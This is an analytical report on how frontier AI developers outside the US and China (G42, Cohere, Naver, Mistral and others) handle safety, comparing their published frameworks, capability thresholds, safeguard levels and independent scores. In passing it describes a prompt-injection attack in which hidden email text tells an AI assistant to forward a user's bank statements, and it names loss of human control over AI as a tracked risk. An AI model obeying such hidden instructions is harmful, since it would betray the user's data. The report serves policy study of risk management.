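# Safety practices of frontier AI developers outside the United States and China

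## The developers and the practices in question

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, program computers and carry out long tasks on their own. American and Chinese companies build the strongest models. A smaller group of developers elsewhere also trains large models: Mistral in France; Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber in Russia; the technology group G42 and two research institutions in the United Arab Emirates; Naver and LG in South Korea; and Cohere in Canada. This report covers what these developers do to keep their models from causing harm and how much of that work they make public.

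A practical reason to study these developers separately is that four of them released large models for anyone to download between September and November 2026. They were, in order, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, Yandex, Mistral and Sber. Each released its model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used or take it back.

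These companies also market independence as a reason to buy their models. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral pitches Large 4, its latest model, to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. The industry calls this sovereign AI, meaning models that a country builds or runs under its own control so that it does not depend on foreign suppliers. A government that buys a model for this reason also gets the developer's safety practices, whether they are strong or weak.

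### Who counts as a frontier developer

In this report, a frontier developer is a company or institute that trains its own large general-purpose models, at or near the level of the best in its country or region. Most writing on AI safety uses "frontier" more strictly, for models about as capable as the best in the world, but few if any developers outside the United States and China would meet that standard. Whether a developer trains its own models is the most important part of the definition used here, and it makes some cases hard to classify.

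Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it, pays for its computers and sells its models. It falls outside the group because control matters more here than location. Excluding it has a drawback, since much of its staff works under British law, but counting it as British would be more misleading. The United Kingdom would appear to have a home-grown developer with an American giant's budget, and comparing countries by market size would no longer make sense.

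Yandex split into two companies in 2024. Under pressure from sanctions, its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors and took the name Nebius. The Russian company kept the search engine, the Alice assistant and the language models, so this report covers Yandex but not Nebius, which mainly rents out computing power.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, would have belonged here a year ago, but it no longer counts as a frontier developer because it has stopped training general-purpose models. In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and ended development of its Jamba models, according to *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. The newspaper expected much of the engineering team to move to Nebius, though AI21 denied that it had sold itself.

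G42 trains models and runs data centres. This report includes it because of the models it trains, chiefly the Arabic and English Jais family. A company that only hosts other people's models has to secure the machines, but it does not control how the models are trained or which requests they refuse. The report therefore considers G42's data centres only where they affect a model's safety, for instance where someone could steal the weights.

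The hardest case to classify is a national model built on foreign weights. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 presented the reasoning model K2 Think as an Emirati achievement. They had built it by further training Qwen 2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. Most of such a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, come from the original developer's training, so a team that has only built models this way does not meet the definition. The team is still responsible for its changes, and further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

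Developers borrow from others to different degrees. Yandex trained its September 2026 model on its own data without starting from another developer's weights, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*. Naver's cloud company uses the American chipmaker Nvidia's training techniques, software and datasets for its HyperCLOVA X models and adds its own Korean data, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*. Sber's GigaChat 4 uses a method for handling long texts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This report includes all three companies because developers everywhere freely use each other's methods and datasets, and excluding those that do would exclude every developer.

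### Four kinds of work that companies call safety

When a developer writes that it "takes safety seriously", it may have in mind any of four quite different jobs.

One practice is preventing severe risk, meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI systems escaping human control. For example, a person with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium. The developer needs to know before release whether the model could really help, and needs a plan in case it could.

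Content moderation is more familiar. For example, a homework app refuses when a schoolchild asks it for cruel jokes about a classmate. Nobody's life is at stake, but such requests are constant and are what most users and newspapers notice.

AI security protects the system, its data and its users from attackers. An attacker can harm a user through the model, for example by hiding text in an email that instructs the user's AI assistant to forward their bank statements to a stranger.

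Ethical principles concern how a system treats people when it works as intended. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, a man and a woman with the same income and debts should get the same answer.

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that never produces rude language may still be very good at helping users write malware, and a heavily guarded server may hold a model that discriminates. Companies often put all four jobs under one heading. On the web page for its Frontier AI Safety Framework, G42 lists fairness and inclusiveness among its principles, names biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, prescribes filters on user inputs, and sets four levels of protection against the theft of weights. Doing all of this is fine, but counting safety documents is a poor way to compare companies,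 because a pledge of fairness and a test for help with bioweapons would each count as one.

### The developers in late 2026

The table is current as of early December 2026. Its last column relies partly on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of safety frameworks compiled by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, at what level of capability it must act, and what it will then do. The list dates from December 2025, so a company missing from it may have published a framework since.

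| Developer | Country | Owner | Flagship model | Weights | Main public safety document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Founders and private investors | Large 4 (October 2026) | Open | No safety framework on METR's list |
| Yandex | Russia | Russian investors | Alice AI; newest base model September 2026 | Base model open | AI-SAFE, a guide to securing AI systems |
| Sber | Russia | Russian state (majority) | GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | Open | Threat model for AI cybersecurity |
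| G42 | UAE | Abu Dhabi investors; Microsoft has a minority stake | Jais family | Open | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon-H1 family | Open | No safety framework on METR's list |
| MBZUAI | UAE | Abu Dhabi university | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | Open | Not on METR's list |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed company | HyperCLOVA X | Closed; smaller versions open | AI Safety Framework |
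| LG AI Research | South Korea | LG Group | K-EXAONE 2.5 (November 2026) | Free online access | Ethics principles and a yearly accountability report |
| Samsung | South Korea | Listed company | Gauss family | Closed | On-device AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | Private investors | Command family | Earlier versions open for non-commercial use | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Founders and investors, among them Nvidia and Google | None since May 2026 | None current | Not on METR's list |

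The word "flagship" doesn't quite fit some of these companies' models. Yandex's September release is an experimental base model for testing designs for a later reasoning model, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026). LG's newest model is also a technology trial. In *LG AI연구원, ‘K-엑사원 2.5’ API 전면 무료 개방*, 이 (2026) described it as the result of further training of the model LG built for Korea's sovereign AI programme.

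Naver's progress is less clear. 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported that in June Naver was developing a HyperCLOVA X model with 500 billion parameters for the second half of the year. At the end of October, 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, was still describing improvements to the existing model and new versions for particular industries.

TII, the applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, has recently released small and specialised models. TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) announced a 7-billion-parameter model and an Arabic model, and *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the Emirati dialect in October. MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, now better indicates what Abu Dhabi can build.

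Cohere's row may soon need updating, because the company has announced that it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulators' approval in mid-September, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). If the deal goes through, a single safety framework written in Canada will presumably have to cover a company based partly in the European Union.

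### How far they stand from the leaders

The best of these models are well behind the leading models. Models are usually compared on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers. The current version combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The index measures ability and contains no test for dangerous uses.

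When Mistral previewed Large 4 in October 2026, the model scored 38 in Artificial Analysis's evaluation and ranked 64th of 225, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Fewer than 63 distinct models may have ranked above it, because Artificial Analysis tests one model at several effort settings and lists each separately, as its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* shows. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China. Open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did better.

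Three weeks later the gap grew from 20 points to 33, although no model had changed. On 27 October Artificial Analysis issued a new version of the index in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade article, reports that Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points each. Their makers may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tests may cover areas where these models are weak. Either way, the new scores are probably a safer guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar work. The new index also puts Large 4 level with Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's claim at launch to be significantly ahead of every open model from the US or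 Europe.

Scores from different dates are not comparable. K2 Horizon's score of 47 on 3 September, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), looks better than Mistral's 38, but Artificial Analysis revised the index on 4 and 7 September. If Downing's ranking is right, those revisions must have lowered K2 Horizon's score by more than nine points. This is an inference, though a plausible one given what happened in October.

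Sber's evidence comes from its own tests, in which GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek 4.1 on command-line tasks but scored 24% on a set of hard academic questions, compared with DeepSeek's 43% (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*).

A model's average score can also hide the ability that matters most for safety, so a developer far behind on the general index can still have a model whose hacking skills call for care. Mistral says Large 4 ranks among the world's top five on a separate Artificial Analysis index of cybersecurity skill. Part of its lead on one of the tests behind that ranking comes from a difference in safeguards, because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuse the task and score near zero.

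### What companies say and what they do

Nearly everything in the table's last column is a company's description of itself. These documents are good evidence of what a developer has promised and which risks it thought worth naming, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do day to day. METR warns that including a policy in its list does not mean it endorses the policy's substance.

Some promises are easy to check. In early October, Mistral said it would release Large 4's weights by the end of the month, and Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, confirmed that it did so on the 29th. Reuters (2026) reported in the headline *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* that MBZUAI had released its K2 Horizon models with their training data. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the licence in order but the promised data still missing.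 A delay of one day proves little about the institute, but it does show how a promise can be reported as fulfilled before it is. Any outsider could catch this error by looking for the data, but most safety measures can't be checked that way.

At its third level of protection for model weights, G42's framework prescribes encryption and a rule that no one person can open the vault alone. A governance board is to oversee compliance and investigate incidents. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the board has ever met or whether an engineer can get around the vault rule. The last phase of G42's timetable, continuous improvement and outside collaboration, is due after twelve months, which means early 2026 if the timetable started when the framework was published in February 2025. G42 also promised a transparency report every year. Reports that included dates, test results and incidents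 would be far better evidence of its practices than the promise to publish them.

A company may also do more than it publishes, because it lacks the staff to write up its practices or because it reports to a regulator in private. Mistral had no safety framework on METR's list, yet by its own account it had cybersecurity specialists and state authorities try to make Large 4 misbehave before it released the model's weights. Establishing what a company does requires evidence that the company did not write itself, such as outside tests, a regulator's findings, incident records and testimony from people who worked there. Such evidence is scarce for most of the developers in the table. A missing document is a reason to look into a company's practices, but it is not enough to establish what they are.

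## Safety frameworks and the promises made at Seoul

The safety frameworks in the table go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. They are usually called the Seoul commitments, after that week's summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them by the announcement, and four more joined later. Six of the twenty signatories are neither American nor Chinese: Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung and TII. Yandex, Sber, LG, MBZUAI and AI21 Labs are not signatories.

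### What the companies promised

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also sets out what a framework should contain.

A company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company addressed it. Most companies use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. One might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to illustrate them with concrete situations. They also agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

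The framework must then describe mitigations, such as changing how the model behaves or guarding unreleased weights against theft, and a procedure for models that reach a threshold. As part of that procedure, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

Companies settle all this in advance because they may judge risk differently once they have paid for a training run and have customers waiting. A threshold published a year earlier is harder to dismiss. The signatories also promised to assign staff and money to the work and to report publicly on how they carry it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, but should still share them with trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

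The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could keep its word by setting them so high that no model will ever reach them. The signatories also limited their promises to "frontier AI", which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, this definition excludes every model that the six companies have today. It is hard to see why they would have signed if they meant to exclude their own models, and G42, Cohere and Naver published documents anyway.

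### Who published

G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025 and Cohere (2025) followed on 11 February, the last day of the French summit. The third framework, Naver's, differs from both and has its own section later.

Mistral and TII are absent from METR's list, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still named both as missing in a version revised after February 2026. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on AI risk management.

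A short safety framework can be enough for a developer whose models are not yet at the frontier. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies, and it begins with preliminary tests that require few resources. TII could argue that its recent models are too small to need a framework, but it cannot recall the weights it publishes, which is a reason to run such tests even on small models.

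Samsung is harder to classify because METR lists its on-device framework separately from the twelve it counts. An on-device model runs on the phone or appliance, so it has to be small. If the framework's title is accurate, it covers the models least likely to give anyone serious help with a weapon and leaves out any larger ones.

On METR's list, three of these six signatories have a framework, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories and none of the three Chinese ones. These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions, and published frameworks can differ widely, as G42's and Cohere's do.

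### How G42's framework works

G42 describes its framework as a collaboration with SaferAI and METR. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), went further and said that his organisation co-wrote it. The framework resembles those of the leading American companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks, including capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for halting. Only six frameworks, including G42's, have all nine.

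G42 monitors two kinds of risk, biological and cybersecurity. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new and much more damaging ones. It crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. When G42 announced the framework, it also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but its summary page lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible later additions. The framework has no separate threshold for chemical weapons, although one of its safeguard levels is meant to stop users from getting advice on them.

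G42 first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold with inexpensive tests, using public and in-house sets of questions on the dangerous subject. If the model scores lower on the public tests than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. For example, if an American model answered 60% of a public virology test correctly and a thorough evaluation cleared it, a G42 model that scored 55% on the same test would need no further testing.

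This is sensible for a company well behind the leaders, because a thorough biological evaluation takes specialists and money. But the comparison can be misleading. If the American developer had tuned its model to the public test, its 60% would be inflated, and the G42 model could be more dangerous despite scoring lower. In the passage METR quotes, G42 also does not specify who must have cleared the outside model, or how.

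When simpler tests cannot rule out danger, G42 promises a dangerous-capability evaluation, an in-depth test of whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers are to bring out the model's full capabilities by refining their prompts, training it further, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. G42 says it may also test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.

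The answer determines which safeguards the model needs. G42 has one set of four levels for protection against theft and another set for protection against misuse by the model's users.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Thieves, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to get the weights |
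| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts to get round the safeguards | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
| 4 | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to get round the safeguards | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights |

G42's safeguards against misuse get stricter at each level, but its top two levels of protection against theft are almost identical, and level 4 even omits algorithmic secrets. G42 has not yet specified which models need the protections at levels 3 and 4. It has promised that once a model reaches a threshold, it will write a more advanced threshold that calls for safeguards such as those at level 3.

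The second level requires G42 to make theft of a model's weights highly unlikely, which rules out publishing them. Any G42 model that crosses a threshold therefore has to stay closed. G42 has published the weights of its Jais models, in effect treating them as level 1, which is probably the right level for them.

As a last resort, G42's framework requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection against theft. The pause is as strong as anything in the Seoul text, but the restriction is weaker, since a company can restrict a model to a few customers and still sell it.

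When it announced the framework, G42 named the governance board's four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for having a dedicated risk committee of managers, and no other company scored above 25%. However, all four members are G42 executives, and the company's Executive Leadership Committee approves any change to the framework. The board can slow down a product that the leadership wants to sell, but nothing quoted from the framework gives it the final decision. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and both the board and the leadership are to receive evaluation results at least every six months.

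G42 also promised internal audits and a yearly external audit of its compliance with the framework. Stelling and colleagues rated the external audit promise the strongest of its kind among the twelve companies. A compliance audit can establish that G42 ran the required tests, but not necessarily that the tests were any good. None of the twelve companies has committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

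### What Cohere wrote

Cohere, by contrast, wrote its framework for business customers. Most of its nineteen pages address the concerns of banks, hospitals and government offices that a language model might embarrass them, break the law or leak their data.

Cohere (2025) sorts the risks of its models into malicious use, such as generating malware or child abuse material, and harmful outputs in ordinary use. It then rates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business setting. Discrimination when summarising job applicants' CVs rates high on both. Malware rates high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, because employers usually control what staff may do with company software. Stelling and colleagues, who otherwise criticised Cohere, judged this the clearest method of ranking risks in the twelve frameworks.

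The ratings depend on the setting, and Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. This is a problem for models with public weights, because a person who downloads one of Cohere's earlier Command models at home has no employer to enforce an acceptable-use policy. The low likelihood Cohere assigns to malware therefore applies to its paying customers, not to everyone who has its models.

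To reduce risk, Cohere filters inputs and outputs, lets customers choose a stricter or looser "safety mode", and does red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. It also hires outside firms to try to break into its systems before significant releases. Where Cohere can see how customers use a model, it watches for abuse and closes offending accounts. Many customers run the models on their own machines, where Cohere cannot see how they are used, so it relies on those customers to monitor for abuse.

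Cohere considers a model safe and secure enough to launch when tests find no significant regressions from earlier versions, a rule it calls its "bright line". The rule protects against carelessness, since it stops a new model from becoming ruder or easier to trick than the old one, but it leaves a serious gap in protection against severe risk. A new model may refuse exactly as many harmful requests as the old one yet know far more virology, which makes the harmful answers it does give more dangerous. The comparison would not flag this change, because ordinary tests count greater knowledge as progress.

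Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. Cohere's framework has four of METR's nine elements: protection of model weights, safeguards on deployed models, accountability and a plan for updates. Cohere published the framework on time, but left out the capability thresholds and the conditions for halting deployment or development that were part of the Seoul promise.

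### Do Cohere's reasons hold up?

Cohere left these parts out deliberately and explained why, which most companies don't do for the risks they omit. It describes a common industry approach of setting thresholds for catastrophic dangers such as nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere thinks the research on whether models will gain such abilities and cause real harm is too immature and too opaque to build on. Its main example is biology, where it says existing studies look only at access to information and ignore the other steps, from obtaining materials to releasing a pathogen. It adds that these studies don't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere prefers to work on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

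OpenAI, which has far more powerful models than Cohere, also has no formal thresholds for nuclear weapons and self-replication. METR's extracts show that OpenAI lists both as "research categories", areas that do not meet its criteria for such thresholds, in some cases because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. G42 has also put off autonomy. But OpenAI says work on these areas is needed now, while Cohere says only that "more work is needed" and does not commit to doing any.

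The argument about biology is weaker. Competitors define the danger partly by comparing a model's help with what other sources offer. Amazon asks whether a model helps beyond what internet search and other public tools offer, and OpenAI measures help against the tools that people had in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise "compared to other available resources". Companies had also begun to study how much help models give. In early 2025 Anthropic tested whether access to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, and whether the model could go beyond giving information and automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI concluded that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with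 known biological threats.

Cohere's own criterion would include biology, because how well a model answers hard virology questions can be measured today. Cohere could fairly reply that companies ran these tests on their own products, and that no such test covers the whole chain from a question to an outbreak. But if nobody knows how much a model helps, a developer has more reason to check its own.

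Cohere could have made a better argument, that its models are too far behind the leaders to be dangerous in this way. G42's shortcut relies on that argument and stops applying as soon as a G42 model overtakes the models that evaluators have cleared. Cohere instead objects to the state of the research, without naming any finding that would change its mind.

### Revisions and use

G42's and Cohere's frameworks were apparently still in their first versions at the end of 2025, since METR's list gives a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but not for either of them. The leading developers have kept revising theirs. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has reached version 3.1.

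Revising a safety framework does not always improve it. Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the frameworks at xAI and Google DeepMind and found that both companies had made some commitments vaguer. xAI, for example, dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Still, G42 promised a yearly external review of its framework, and in a field that moves this fast, it would be surprising if such a review led to no changes in the first version.

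METR and SaferAI compared the texts of the frameworks, so their work does not show whether G42 or Cohere has used its framework to decide on a release. G42 has an "X-Risks Leaderboard" that tests models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, according to Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's G42 unveils AI safety framework*. That suggests it has people who can run the preliminary tests. But the framework calls for more than a ranking of models. It requires G42 to determine whether a particular model of its own is above or below a threshold and to apply the safeguards that follow. For Cohere, the equivalent evidence that it had used its framework would be the results of its final pre-launch evaluation, including what it counted as a significant regression.

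### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification means finding the dangers, risk analysis means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. Each criterion is also weighted individually. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it addresses in an exemplary way, and commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may".

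| Framework | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. Yet a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting measures already in use.

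G42, an Abu Dhabi company with modest models, ranks third in the table, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and, surprisingly, ahead of Google DeepMind. Its lead over Google DeepMind comes entirely from governance. G42 names its board, audits and reporting channels, while Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate" governance bodies without saying which. Google DeepMind scores higher on identification, analysis and treatment, and without governance it would average about 23%, compared with just under 20% for G42.

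Governance is also the easiest part of a framework to write down. A company can copy a committee structure from banking, but there is no settled method for measuring how much a model would help a terrorist. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 has promised to pause development if it cannot secure a dangerous model, which requires nothing of the company unless it has such a model.

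The study also has a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. Campos, who founded SaferAI, co-wrote the study and was the lead author of the earlier paper that supplied its criteria. This could raise G42's score without any bad faith, because people who help to draft a framework will naturally include what they think it should contain, and will then find it there when they grade it. METR's count of nine elements is not an independent check, because METR also helped G42.

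The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them. Some conclusions hold despite the conflict. Readers can confirm from the texts that G42 has thresholds and a halting rule and that Cohere has neither. G42's four-point lead over Google DeepMind is less certain, because a slightly stricter marker or different weights could reverse it.

A larger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues did not look at model cards, the documents that developers release with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits, or at anything that happens inside the companies. They scored whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is well designed. The comparison with the leaders is also out of date, because the study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

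### One test result under both frameworks

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between G42 and Cohere. Suppose each has finished training a new model, and the same experiment gives the same result for both. Forty volunteers, who have each taken one introductory biology course, write plans for producing a known pathogen. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Experts judge 11 of the 20 plans written with the model workable, compared with 2 of the 20 written without it.

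G42 might never run the experiment, because it could presume the model safe if the model scored below a cleared outside model on the public biology tests. If the model scored higher and G42 went on to the in-depth evaluation, the result would closely fit the biological threshold, since the volunteers have exactly the introductory experience that G42 describes. The company could still dispute this, because a workable plan is not a weapon and G42 gives no number for how much help is too much. But it would have to defend dismissing a jump from 2 to 11 before its own governance board.

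Once G42 accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, it must add safeguards strong enough that a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice, which in practice means filtering requests and monitoring use. It must also protect the weights from theft, which rules out publishing them. If the filters fail in testing, G42 must restrict the model's deployment, and if it cannot protect the weights, it must pause further development. It must also add the next, higher threshold to its framework. G42 has promised to share more detailed information with the UAE government than with the public, so officials might learn of the result long before anyone else.

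Cohere has no rule requiring the experiment. The company might discover the problem through red-teaming or the subject experts it consults, and its framework would then offer two ways to assess it. The first is to compare the new model with the previous one. If Cohere never ran this experiment on the old model, it has no earlier result to compare with, and if the new model refuses dangerous requests as often as the old one did, the comparison shows no regression. The second is to rate the problem's likelihood and severity. The severity would surely be very high, but by the reasoning Cohere applies to malware, the likelihood in a business setting would be low.

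The decision would then fall to the chief scientist, who could delay the launch, order new filters or go ahead. A responsible person would probably delay, but Cohere's framework does not require it, so the outcome depends on who holds the job and how badly the company needs the launch.

If both companies ignored the result and put the weights online, critics could point to the security level that G42 had violated. No rule in Cohere's framework clearly forbids the release, so its critics would have to appeal to the commitments it signed at Seoul.

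## From model risk to service risk at Naver and other Korean developers

The hypothetical experiment with forty volunteers measures what a model can do, whatever product it is used in. A company can also assess how each of its products affects users. Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, took mainly the first approach in 2024 and moved to the second in 2026.

Testing a model's abilities and reviewing the products built on it can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a company uses one model for both a weather page and a service that advises patients on medicine doses. Product reviewers would treat the two very differently, because a wrong dose can kill, while a wrong answer about rain is usually a minor inconvenience. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result for both. But if the model could also give instructions for making nerve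 gas, the product reviews could easily miss it, because few people writing a checklist for a weather page would think to include that.

### The 2024 framework

Naver published its first AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul commitments and well before G42 or Cohere published theirs. The framework addressed two dangers (NAVER, 2024). The first was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Naver described the outcome as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as developing biochemical weapons.

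For loss of control, Naver used a scale with three levels of technology, called hyperscale, frontier and future AI. It aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Naver accepted training compute as a proxy for performance, so if, for example, it finished a model in February with seven times the compute of one it had evaluated in January, the new model would need an evaluation at once.

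Naver published this schedule for its evaluations but very little about their content. It promised to "look for signs of alarm" but did not name a test, or a result that would make it stop. Crossing the sixfold threshold leads only to another evaluation, although the rule resembles a capability threshold.

It is also unclear whether the schedule covered Naver's own models. Naver defined frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist in the next few years, and set no evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems. In a longer copy of the same framework, NAVER (2024) called its own Korean model "hyperscale". Naver probably meant to include this model, since it also wrote that large language models should have periodic reviews, but a literal reading would not require the company to evaluate it on that schedule.

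For misuse, Naver used a matrix that classified systems by whether they had a general or a special purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

A system for developing biochemical materials has a special purpose, so at best only qualified users would get it. The bottom right cell contained Naver's strictest rule. Naver put the rule more softly in its press release, saying it would hold back any system that needed extensive safeguards, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risk enough.

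This is the framework for which Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 10%.

### How ASF 2.0 works

Naver presented the second version of its AI Safety Framework, ASF 2.0, at a forum in Seoul on 8 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). It is organised around services such as search and shopping, and the people those services can hurt.

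NAVER (2026) lists three subjects of protection: users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver does not define the ecosystem, but it presumably includes the shops, advertisers and publishers that depend on its platform. The paper also lists three protected values: life and physical safety, economic value, and the prevention of unjust discrimination. Combining subjects with values gives nine kinds of risk. If a recipe assistant recommends a poisonous mushroom, the risk is to users' physical safety. If a search summary is so complete that nobody clicks through to the newspaper that did the reporting, the risk is to the ecosystem's economic value.

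Naver next uses its AI Impact Assessment Matrix to determine how much work a service needs before launch. A service belongs to the "special domain" if it uses high-impact AI as Korean law defines it, and otherwise to the general domain. Naver then estimates the impact on the nine kinds of risk. In the general domain, it also considers whether the service's scope is broad or narrow, because a service with many uses can go wrong in more ways.

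| Service | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Safety measures suited to the service, in advance |
| General domain, high expected impact or broad scope | Notable risk | Safety measures suited to the service, in advance |
| General domain, narrow scope, low impact | Low risk | Basic safety measures, then fixes after launch |

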